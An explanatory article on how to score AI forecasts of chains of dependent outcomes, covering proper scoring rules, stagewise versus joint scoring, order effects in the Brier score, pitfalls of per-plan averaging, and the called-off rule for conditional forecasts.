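# Scoring AI forecasts of long chains of dependent outcomes

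## What does it mean to score a forecast of a chain?

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. Once the outcome is known, a formula called a scoring rule combines it with the forecast to produce a score for how good the forecast was. A single score is weak evidence of skill because a sensible forecast can be unlucky, but an average over a few hundred questions is a fair guide. Meteorologists have compared forecasters this way since Glenn Brier published his rule in 1950, and researchers now compare AI systems the same way.

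Nearly all of that practice concerns questions taken one at a time, but many of the outcomes people want to forecast come in sequence. For example, a drug has to pass its trials before a regulator can approve it, and be approved before anyone can sell it. A *chain* is a sequence of outcomes in which the probability of a later one depends on earlier ones. Each outcome is a *stage*, and a *branch* is one possible course of events through the chain. The world reaches a branch if events follow it.

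Ten yes/no variables produce 2^10 branches. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, remarks that it would be crazy to ask people to forecast them all, but that asking an AI system would only cost somewhat more. Language models have therefore made it easy to get 1,024 probabilities, but it is much less clear how to tell a good set from a bad one.

### A plan with three stages

Suppose a plan has three stages, and each begins only if the one before it succeeded. The true probability of success is 0.8 at stage one, 0.75 at stage two and 0.5 at stage three, given that the plan reaches that stage. The plan can end in four ways. It fails at stage one with probability 0.2. It fails at stage two with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, because it must first get through stage one. It fails at stage three with probability 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3, and it succeeds with the same probability, because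 stage three is equally likely to succeed or fail.

| Stage | Chance the plan gets this far | Chance of success if it does | Chance of success overall | Chance the plan fails here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The third column holds *conditional forecasts*, each giving the probability of one outcome given that another has occurred. The fourth holds *marginal forecasts*, each giving the probability of one outcome whatever happens to the others. The two are easy to mix up because a question like "Will stage two succeed?" could mean either. A forecaster who answers with the conditional probability, 0.75, when the questioner wanted the marginal one is off by 0.15 even if they judged the plan correctly.

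A *joint forecast* gives a probability for every combination of stage outcomes. Three yes/no outcomes have eight combinations, but a stage here can succeed only if the earlier ones did, so four combinations have probability zero and the other four are the endings just worked out. The joint forecast determines every marginal and conditional probability. For example, adding the probabilities of the endings in which stage two succeeds gives its marginal probability, 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and dividing that by the 0.8 for stage one gives the conditional probability, 0.75. Multiplying the conditional forecasts gives the joint forecast, provided there is one for each stage given the outcomes of all earlier stages.

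Marginal forecasts are usually not enough to rebuild the joint forecast. They are enough in this plan because success at a later stage implies success at all the earlier ones, so the chance of failing at stage two is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This dependence also limits which marginal forecasts are *coherent*, meaning that they could all come from one probability distribution. Marginals of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 are incoherent here, since stage three cannot succeed more often than stage two.

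Scoring only the final result can hide large errors about individual stages. Suppose the three stages of a plan have true chances of success of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, and a forecaster gives them 0.4, 0.75 and 1. Both sets of numbers multiply to 0.3, so the forecast for the whole plan is exactly right, and no score on whether the plan succeeds can reveal the errors. Yet the forecaster puts the chance of failure at stage one at 0.6 when it is really 0.2, which would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to pay for that stage.

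### Why honest reports score best

Two scoring rules do most of the work in this field. For a single event, write *q* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the squared difference, $(q-y)^2$. It is a loss, so lower is better. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln *q* if the event occurs and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Written like this it is a reward, so higher is better, though it is never above zero. (Many references flip the sign and treat it as a loss, among them scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software library for evaluating forecasts.)

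A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse one. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the loss is the absolute difference between *q* and *y*, forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes stage one will succeed with probability 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 if they report 0.8, but only 0.2 if they report 1.

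The Brier score doesn't have this problem. If the event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term is out of the forecaster's hands. The first is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one. For the log score the expected reward is $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and its slope with respect to *q* is

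$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above *p*, so the expected reward peaks only at *q* = *p*. Both rules are strictly proper for one event.

A forecast's *excess score* is its expected loss minus the expected loss of reporting the true probability. For the Brier score, this is $(q-p)^2$. Reporting 0.9 for stage one when the true probability is 0.8 adds 0.01 to the 0.16 that a forecaster who reports 0.8 expects to lose. Under the log score, reporting 0.9 adds about 0.044, and reporting 1 adds an infinite amount, because it gives probability zero to an outcome that happens one time in five.

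The reason these rules work can be seen by plotting expected reward against the true probability. A fixed report earns one reward if the outcome is yes and another if it is no, so its expected reward is a straight line. An honest forecaster's report changes with the true probability, and the expected reward follows a curve. For the Brier score, with its sign flipped to make it a reward, this curve is $p^2-p$, which is convex, and each report's line is tangent to it at that report. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere else, so a dishonest report always has a lower expected reward than an honest one. scoringrules gives the general result that, for an outcome with finitely many categories, a rule is proper if and only if a convex function generates it in this way.

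That leaves many proper rules, and they can rank inaccurate forecasters differently. For example, a branch might have a true probability of 0.1, with one forecaster saying 0.01 and another 0.2. The first does slightly better on the Brier score, with an expected penalty 0.0081 above that of a correct forecast, compared with 0.01 for the second. But the second does much better on the log score, with an excess of about 0.037 compared with 0.14 for the first, because the log score heavily penalizes forecasters who nearly rule out something that then happens. Long chains contain many small probabilities, so the choice of rule matters more for them than for a typical election question.

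Both rules extend to outcomes with more than two possibilities. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The Brier score becomes the sum of the squared differences over all the possibilities, which is twice the single-event version when there are only two. If the three-stage plan succeeds, a forecaster who gave the true joint forecast gets a log score of ln 0.3 (about −1.20) and a Brier score of 0.66.

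### What separate questions leave out

In the three-stage plan, the marginal forecasts determined the joint forecast, which is unusual. For example, a plan might have ten stages, with a different team in each stage building one part of a machine that needs all ten parts. Every stage goes ahead whatever happens to the others, and each has a 0.9 probability of success. If the stages are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If they either all succeed or all fail, that probability is 0.9. If exactly one stage always fails, and each is equally likely to be the one, the probability is 0. Ten marginal forecasts of 0.9 are therefore compatible with any probability of overall success from 0 to 0.9.

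Real chains usually fall between these cases because their stages share a cause. Suppose all ten teams depend on the same funder, who stays solvent with probability 0.9. Each team succeeds with probability 0.98 if the funder stays solvent and 0.18 if not. Each team's marginal probability of success is again 0.9, and the chance that all ten succeed is now about 0.74. The funder's solvency is a *latent variable*, an unobserved or not yet resolved cause that several outcomes share.

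Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that each of a machine's ten parts will work. One believes the parts fail independently, and the other believes they all work or all fail together. Both report 0.9 for every part, so they get the same score on every question under the Brier score, the log score or any other rule that scores the questions one by one. They remain tied even if seven parts work and three fail, an outcome the second forecaster considered impossible. Collecting more data doesn't help. After enough machines, an evaluator could see from the outcomes that the parts tend to fail together, but could not credit the forecaster who had known this, because both gave the same answers. A conditional question would separate them. Given that the first part failed, the forecaster who believes in independence would put the probability that the second works at 0.9, and the other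 would put it at 0.

Each of the ten scores is strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest marginal probability for each outcome. But the scores can't assess the forecaster's beliefs about how the outcomes depend on one another, because the forecast doesn't include those beliefs.

Dependence affects how widely the scores scatter. The expected Brier score is 0.09 per question whether the stages are independent or all succeed or fail together. If they are independent, the average over the ten is 0.17 or lower about 93% of the time. If they succeed or fail together, it is 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 the tenth time. This wider spread makes it worthwhile, in some contests, to gamble on a shared cause.

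### How good AI forecasters are at single questions

The best-known test of AI forecasters is ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It draws yes/no questions from prediction markets and regularly updated data series, then scores the forecasts by Brier score as events resolve. The original design also had paired questions. No model can have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them when the systems submit their forecasts. The systems are compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

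The gap between AI models and superforecasters has closed quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, and projected parity for November 2026. Four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which call for more judgement about one-off events.

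Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, criticizes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so the two sides never answered the same questions and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier Good Judgment Project research found that teams do better. The AI systems may also rely on market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

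The complaint about the old baseline is fair, and the Institute lists it among its own caveats. The copying figure is weaker evidence because it concerns an older model, and nobody has shown whether the current leaders also copy. A contest in which people and machines answer the same questions in the same season would help most.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The margin had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment had cited these contests as showing the professionals ahead "by a large margin", which is no longer true. Still, four professionals finished above every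 individual bot in the summer. A Metaculus "team" is also a statistical aggregate (for a yes/no question, the median), so the result doesn't show how well a group that argues and revises together could do. In another Metaculus competition, the Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in late August, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. Humans and the best bots seem roughly equal, with the lead depending on the contest.

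This parity is all on separate questions. ForecastBench's questions are yes/no. In Metaculus's spring contest, the questions that both professionals and bots answered included multiple-choice and numeric ones, but each was still separate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) observe in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that users typically ask an AI forecaster each question independently, even when the events are related.

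Skill on single questions may not carry over to linked ones. Writing in November 2026, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tried conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. A proper measurement was then some months away. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a test inside a strategy game, where they can copy a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what follows. So far they have tried only two changes, switching a civilization's government and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

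## Should a chain be scored as a whole or stage by stage?

An evaluator can score a forecast of the three-stage plan in three ways. The simplest is to ask only for the probability that the whole plan succeeds and score it. The second is to ask for a joint forecast and score it on the ending that occurs. The third, stagewise scoring, is to ask for a conditional forecast at each stage, score it if the plan gets that far, and add up the scores. If the plan fails at stage two, the evaluator adds the scores for stages one and two and leaves the stage-three forecast unscored.

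The overall question is the cheapest to run, but it can't detect errors about the stages that cancel out. Stagewise scoring can. Take a forecaster who reverses the true numbers and reports 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, which still multiply to 0.3. Under the log score, reporting *q* when the truth is *p* has an expected excess of

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and a stage adds this amount only when the plan reaches it. Stage one adds 0.193. Stage two adds nothing, because the forecast there is right. The excess at stage three is 0.223, but the plan gets there only 60% of the time, so it adds 0.134 on average. The reversed forecast therefore costs about 0.33 nats per plan (a nat is the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms). Over ten similar plans the gap averages 3.3 nats, which means that the accurate forecaster typically gave the observed run of endings about 26 times the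 probability that the other one did.

Scoring the chain as a whole is still good enough for someone who will only bet on overall success. It also requires only one ruling on what happened, while stagewise scoring requires one for every stage, and people may disagree about whether a given stage of a real plan succeeded.

Joint and conditional forecasts contain the same information, but conditional ones are easier to keep coherent. Any three numbers between 0 and 1 can be the conditional probabilities for a three-stage plan, whereas a joint forecast's probabilities for the four possible endings must sum to 1. It is harder to determine whether adding up stage scores still rewards honest forecasts of the whole chain.

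### Why adding up stage scores rewards honesty

Write *h* for the history of the chain before a given stage, meaning the outcomes of all earlier stages. The true probability of success at stage *t* after history *h* is $p_t(h)$, and the forecaster reports $q_t(h)$. Let *S*(*q*, *y*) be a strictly proper score, written as a reward, and let the evaluator multiply each stage's score by a weight $w_t(h)$. The expected reward for reporting *q* when the truth is *p* is

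$$\bar S(q,p)=p\,S(q,1)+(1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

A stage contributes to the total only along the history that actually happens, which has probability *P*(*h*). The expected total is therefore

$$\sum_t\sum_h P(h)\,w_t(h)\,\bar S\big(q_t(h),\,p_t(h)\big).$$

Each report appears in exactly one term of this sum, and nothing the forecaster reports can change the factor $P(h)\,w_t(h)$ in front of it. The forecaster can therefore choose every report separately. Wherever *P*(*h*) and the weight are both positive, strict propriety makes $q_t(h)=p_t(h)$ the unique best choice. So the sum is strictly proper on every branch that has a positive probability. On a branch with probability zero the forecaster can report anything, but this makes no difference to the joint forecast. (A branch that could have happened and didn't is a different problem, since its forecast goes unscored.)

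*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives a more general form of the result, in which the evaluator can use a different scoring rule at each stage and can choose each rule based on earlier outcomes. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument for language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, so a text is a long chain.

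The conditions on the weights matter. An evaluator may count stage three three times over because most of the money goes there, or give stage two extra weight if stage one went badly. Both weights depend only on what came earlier. But suppose the evaluator thinks failures are more important than successes, and counts a stage twice if it fails. The weight now depends on the outcome of the stage it applies to. In general, if a success has weight *a* and a failure has weight *b*, the best report is

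$$q=\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}.$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a forecaster who believes stage one has a 0.8 probability of success gets the best expected score by reporting 0.67. An evaluator who uses these weights to encourage more care about failures gets pessimistic forecasts instead. A weight that depends on the forecast is also unsafe, because the forecaster can then choose the weight.

The proof doesn't require the scored questions to follow the order of the chain. Dawid and Musio's review *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a composite score as a sum of proper scores for any collection of marginal and conditional forecasts. This score is always proper, and it is strictly proper if each component is strictly proper and the collection determines the joint distribution. The ten separate forecasts of 0.9 for a machine's parts don't meet the second condition. *Proper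 scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) notes the same limitation in weather forecasting, where scores for one place at a time can't assess how the weather in different places is linked.

The timing of the forecasts is a separate choice. The forecaster can submit all three conditional forecasts at the start, or submit each one when the plan reaches that stage. Reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score either way. But a forecaster who waits can use news from after the start, so totals from the two methods measure different skills and shouldn't go in the same ranking.

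### Under the log score the total is the same either way

For the log score, the choice between joint and stagewise scoring makes no difference. If the plan succeeds, an accurate joint forecast earns ln 0.3, and accurate conditional forecasts earn

$$\ln 0.8+\ln 0.75+\ln 0.5=-0.223-0.288-0.693=-1.204=\ln 0.3.$$

Suppose a forecast gives a plan a probability of 0.8 of passing stage one and, if it passes, 0.25 of failing stage two. If the plan fails at stage two, the log scores for the two stages are ln 0.8 and ln 0.25, which add up to ln 0.2, the log of the probability the forecast gave that ending. The stage scores add up to the whole-chain score for any forecast, right or wrong, because a branch's probability is the product of the conditional probabilities along it, and the log of a product is the sum of the logs.

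The order of the stages doesn't change the total log score. Fong and Holmes (2019) point out in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log of a joint probability equals the sum of the log conditional probabilities for any ordering of the data.

When all stages have equal weight, their log scores add up to the log of the joint probability, which has several practical benefits. An evaluator can publish a running total while the plan is under way and never has to revise it. They can compare a forecaster who submitted a table of endings with one who submitted conditional probabilities. They can also split a stage in two without changing anyone's total, provided that the forecasts for the new stages multiply to the old one and the new stages distinguish no extra endings. Unequal weights lose all these benefits. If stage three is counted three times, for example, the total is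 still strictly proper but no longer equals the log of any joint probability.

### The Brier total depends on the order

The Brier score lacks this property. For example, a company might win a licence (A) and sign a partner (B), in either order. A forecaster gives probability 0.3 to both happening, 0.3 to only A, 0.1 to only B, and 0.3 to neither. Both then happen.

A forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.6, event B a probability of 0.4, and both together a probability of 0.3, and both events happen. If the evaluator scores A first, the forecasts are 0.6 for A and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for B given A, and the Brier total is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. If the evaluator scores B first, the forecasts are 0.4 for B and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for A given B, and the total is 0.6² + 0.25² = 0.4225. The scores differ even though the forecaster's beliefs and the outcomes are the same.

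Now add a rival who swaps the two middle numbers, giving 0.1 to A without B and 0.3 to B without A.

| Score if both events happen | A likelier than B (0.6 and 0.4) | B likelier than A (0.4 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, A scored first | 0.41 | 0.4225 |
| Brier, B scored first | 0.4225 | 0.41 |
| Brier, joint forecast | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Log score, any method | −1.20 | −1.20 |

Whoever picks the order picks the winner, even though all of these methods are strictly proper.

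Such differences don't always average out over many questions. Suppose that a bill has a 0.1 chance of getting a vote and, if it does, a 0.5 chance of passing. Ann gets the first number right but puts the second at 0.9. Bob gets the second right but puts the first at 0.2. If an evaluator asks whether there will be a vote and then, if there is one, whether the bill passes, Ann's expected excess Brier score is 0.016 and Bob's is 0.010, so Bob is ahead. If the evaluator instead asks whether the bill will pass and then, if it doesn't, whether it got a vote, Ann's excess is about 0.003 and Bob's is about 0.006, so Ann is ahead. Because these are expected scores, adding more bills of the same kind wouldn't make the two rankings agree. The log score puts Bob ahead in both cases, with an expected excess of 0.037 to Ann's 0.051.

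Dawid and Musio note in their paper on model selection that comparisons under the Hyvärinen score also typically depend on whether data are scored jointly or one piece at a time, although this choice has no effect under the log score. The Hyvärinen score is a rule for continuous quantities that uses the slope and curvature of the log of the forecast density.

A chain often has a natural order in time, and an evaluator who announces that order in advance has little room to manipulate the scores. If there is no natural order, the evaluator can average the totals over several orders. The average is a composite score, so it stays strictly proper, and in the licence example it would be 0.41625 for both forecasters. Ten events have about 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice the evaluator would sample a few.

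Scoring the joint forecast with a single Brier score also avoids choosing an order, but it requires the probability of every branch, including those that didn't happen. That is easy with four endings or even 1,024, but infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10^40 different ten-token texts. Shao and colleagues therefore adopted token-by-token scoring, which requires only the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each step.

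### What makes the logarithm special

Under the log score, the expected loss of an accurate forecaster is $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is the Shannon entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty. For the four endings of the three-stage plan it is 1.366 nats. The entropies of the stages taken one at a time are 0.500, 0.562 and 0.693, and

$$1.366=0.500+0.8\times0.562+0.6\times0.693.$$

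This is the chain rule for entropy. The uncertainty in a chain is the uncertainty at the first stage, plus the uncertainty at each later stage multiplied by the chance of reaching it. The expected excess log score, called relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence, also follows a chain rule. The calculation for the reversed forecast, 0.193 + 0 + 0.6 × 0.223, used this rule.

The logarithm is the only function that works like this. In *A short characterization of relative entropy*, Leinster (2017) proves that only relative entropy and its multiples meet four requirements for a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth: relabelling the outcomes makes no difference, a perfect forecast has zero error, the measure satisfies a mild technical condition (measurability), and it obeys the chain rule.

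The central step of the proof is short. Let *L*(*α*) be the error of a forecaster who gives probability *α* to something that is in fact certain. Split that certain event into two certain steps, to which the forecaster gives probabilities *α* and *β*. Taken as a whole, the event had a forecast of *αβ* and an error of *L*(*αβ*). Taken step by step, the chain rule makes the error *L*(*α*) + *L*(*β*). So

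$$L(\alpha\beta)=L(\alpha)+L(\beta),$$

and the only measurable functions that satisfy this for all *α* and *β* between 0 and 1 are multiples of the logarithm. Entropy itself has a similar theorem, due to Faddeev. In the version that *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives, continuity and the chain rule are enough to determine Shannon entropy up to a constant factor.

Two other theorems also single out the log score. A rule is local if the score depends only on the probability given to what happened, and scoringrules credits Bernardo with the 1979 proof that the log score is essentially the only proper local rule. The theorem doesn't narrow the choice of rule for a single yes/no event, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. Fong and Holmes consider a broad class of running totals of predictive scores for Bayesian models of data whose order carries no information.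 They prove that only the log score gives the same total however the data are ordered or grouped. For markets, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that only the log rule lets people bet on A given B without changing the price of B.

A weakness of scoring long chains with the joint Brier score is that it weights each later stage by the square of the probability of reaching it. This follows from Leinster's chain rule for a family of entropies that includes $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, the loss that an accurate forecaster expects under this score. Stage three of the plan has a weight of 0.36, compared with 0.6 when the evaluator adds up stage scores.

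If a forecaster is wrong only about the last stage, the joint Brier score multiplies the error at that stage by the squared probability of reaching it. For a stage reached one time in a hundred, that weight is one in ten thousand, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about what follows an unlikely event and their score would barely change. Anyone who prefers the Brier score for long chains should therefore use it stage by stage, despite the order problem.

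### The case for a bounded score

These theorems show that anyone who wants scores to add up along a chain must use the log score, but not that this benefit justifies using a score with no lower limit. A single forecast of zero for something that then happens sends the average to minus infinity, and later good forecasts can't raise it. Every extra stage is another opportunity for this. Shao and colleagues cite Selten's 1998 criticism that the score is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

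The sensitivity is a bigger problem if the records contain mistakes. Suppose an evaluator wrongly records one outcome in a hundred, and two forecasters report 0.9999 and 0.99 for events that are in fact certain. The first forecaster is more accurate, but under the log score can expect to lose about 0.036 nats more per question, entirely because of the recording errors. Under the Brier score the difference is about 0.0001. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* reports a similar result for fitting statistical models. One corrupted data point can typically shift a model fitted by the log score without limit, but the shift is bounded for many common models fitted by the Brier score.

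Confident mistakes often deserve large penalties, because someone who acted on a forecast of zero might have bought no insurance. A bounded rule also distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. If a disastrous branch has a true probability of 0.01 and the forecaster says zero, the expected excess Brier score is only 0.0001, which is too small to detect in most benchmarks. A bounded rule can't protect forecasters from large penalties for clerical errors without this insensitivity.

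A common compromise keeps the log score but restricts reports to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, so the worst possible loss at any stage is about 4.6 nats. The rule stays proper but is no longer strictly proper, because someone who believes 0.001 and someone who believes 0.009 both get the score for 0.01. In a chain, the limits have to apply to the conditional forecasts, because a floor of 0.01 under each of 1,024 branches would make the probabilities add up to more than 10.

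Some experiments have tested bounded rules on long chains, but in text generation rather than forecasting. Shao and colleagues trained models to translate and summarize, using the log score, the Brier score or the spherical score (another bounded rule, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by the length of the whole probability vector). Among models trained from scratch, those trained with the log score learned fastest and performed best on all three datasets. When models were first trained with the log score, switching to a bounded rule for the last part of training usually helped. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with the Brier score instead of the log score raised its English-to-German result from 25.42 to 29.15 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

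During one such fine-tuning run, the Brier score and the translations improved while the log score got markedly worse. Improving a model's score under one strictly proper rule can therefore worsen its score under another, even though the same perfect model would be best under both. The experiments show that stagewise Brier scoring is workable on chains of many steps. They provide little evidence about which rule produces better probabilities, because BLEU measures the quality of the text and a model can write well with poorly judged probabilities.

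The log score can't be used for systems that can only produce samples, because it needs the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes one such system, a language model that predicts continuous vectors instead of tokens. Its likelihood can't be computed, so it is trained with a different strictly proper scoring rule.

Statisticians disagree about how much weight to give the log score. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including it in an evaluation, partly because other rules can rank two forecasts differently when the forecast quantity is expressed on another scale. Pic and colleagues see a growing consensus that no single rule is enough and that evaluators should report several. For chains, the log score seems the better default because its total doesn't depend on arbitrary choices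 about how to divide the questions. A Brier score computed stage by stage, in an order fixed beforehand, is a sensible check on whether one or two extreme forecasts decided the result.

### The mistake of averaging over the stages reached

Stagewise scoring might yield a single score for one plan and three for another. Dividing each plan's total by the number of stages it reached would make the totals look more uniform, but it would also let forecasters expect a better score by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

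The three-stage plan shows why. If it fails at stage one, there is one score and the evaluator divides by 1. If it fails at stage two, the evaluator divides by 2, and if it gets to stage three, by 3. With reports $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the expected average log score is

$$0.2\ln(1-q_1)+\frac{0.2}{2}\big[\ln q_1+\ln(1-q_2)\big]+\frac{0.3}{3}\big[\ln q_1+\ln q_2+\ln(1-q_3)\big]+\frac{0.3}{3}\big[\ln q_1+\ln q_2+\ln q_3\big].$$

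Collecting the terms for each report gives

$$\big[0.3\ln q_1+0.2\ln(1-q_1)\big]+\big[0.2\ln q_2+0.1\ln(1-q_2)\big]+\big[0.1\ln q_3+0.1\ln(1-q_3)\big].$$

An expression of the form $a\ln q+b\ln(1-q)$ is largest at *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). The reports that score best are therefore 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for stage one, 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for stage two and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for stage three. The true values are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5. The product of the best-scoring reports is 0.2, but the true chance of overall success is 0.3.

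This happens because the weight on stage one depends on how stage one turns out, and the proof ruled out weights of that kind. Stage one's score is the whole average if the stage fails, because the plan ends there, but only a half or a third of the average if it succeeds, because later stages are scored too. Failure gets the larger weight at every stage except the last, where the evaluator divides by 3 whether the stage succeeds or fails.

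The same answer comes from dividing the probability of each ending by the number of stages reached and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

| Ending | True probability | Stages reached | Probability divided by stages | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at stage one | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fails at stage two | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fails at stage three | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Succeeds | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

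A forecaster who aims for the best average score doubles the stated chance of an early failure, which improves the expected average from −0.72 to −0.67. If the evaluator added up the scores instead, the same reports would score 0.10 nats worse than honest ones. Switching to the Brier score doesn't remove the distortion, because averaging in effect changes the probabilities used to weight the outcomes, and every strictly proper rule then leads to the same distorted reports.

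Longer chains make the distortion worse. If a plan has ten stages that each succeed with probability 0.9, and it stops at the first failure, its true chance of success is 0.35, but the best report under averaging is 0.13. A system trained on such a reward would learn to underestimate the chance that long plans succeed, and people could easily mistake its errors for caution.

Meteorologists met a similar problem with skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency. Skill scores divide by a quantity that depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. They also report Murphy's 1973 finding that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible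 as the number of independent forecasts grows.

An evaluator with many plans can add up all the scores and divide once by the total number of stages reached across all the plans. No single plan then has much effect on the divisor, so the incentive to misreport nearly disappears. Averaging within each plan first and then across plans doesn't have this benefit, however many plans there are. A simpler fix is to divide each plan's total by the number of stages it was meant to have, which is always three here, so the division only rescales the scores.

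Neither fix makes scores on different plans comparable. A forecaster can usually lose more points on a ten-stage plan than on a two-stage one, and some plans are harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

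## How is a conditional forecast scored when its condition may never occur?

Stagewise scoring leaves the stage-three forecast unscored when a plan fails at stage two. Conditional forecasts outside plans have the same problem. An economist might say that unemployment has a 0.4 chance of passing 5% if the central bank raises interest rates in March. If the bank does not raise rates, later unemployment figures cannot show whether 0.4 was a good estimate.

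Evaluators usually score conditional forecasts with the *called-off rule*. The forecaster states a probability *q* for outcome B given condition A. If A occurs, the evaluator scores *q* against B with an ordinary scoring rule. If A doesn't occur, the forecaster gets a score of zero. The name comes from betting, where a bookmaker who calls off a bet returns the stakes.

If the true probability of B given A is *p*, the expected reward is

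$$P(A)\,\bar S(q,p).$$

This is one term of the sum for a whole chain, so a strictly proper rule again makes *q* = *p* the best report. This holds however likely the forecaster thinks A is, provided that A has some chance of happening and the forecast doesn't influence whether it does. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove the general result in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

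The forecaster's score when A fails must not depend on the forecast. Evaluators sometimes accidentally break this requirement by recording a yes or no for a question whose condition never occurred. Suppose the example plan reaches stage three with probability 0.6 and then passes it with probability 0.5. If the evaluator records "no" whenever the plan stops early, the best report is 0.3, the chance that the whole plan succeeds. If the evaluator instead records "yes", following the rule in formal logic that "if A then B" is true when A is false, the best report is 0.7. The best report is 0.5 only if the evaluator calls the question off when the plan stops early.

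Log scores are never above zero, so a called-off question, which scores zero, earns a perfect score. This is harmless when everyone answers the same questions, but a forecaster who can choose questions will look very accurate by choosing conditions that almost never occur. The evaluator can prevent this by subtracting the score of a fixed reference forecast from the forecaster's score, again only if A occurs. Zero then means "no better than the reference", and the rule stays proper because the forecaster can't change the reference.

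### Selecting on the condition and selecting on the outcome

The called-off rule doesn't introduce bias here, even though it discards every case in which A failed and discarding data usually invites bias. If an evaluator scores a forecast of B only when some event E happens, the forecaster's best report is the probability of B given E. The called-off rule sets E to A, the condition named in the question, so the best report is the probability the evaluator asked for. If E is any other event, the forecaster has a reason to answer a different question.

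If an evaluator looks only at plans that reached stage three, stage-three forecasts are scored correctly, but the best reports for stages one and two are both 1, because every one of those plans passed them. Organisations that review plans only after failures are probably more common. Among failed plans, 71% passed stage one, 60% of those passed stage two, and none passed stage three. A forecaster who expects such a review gets the best expected score by reporting 0.71, 0.6 and 0 instead of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5.

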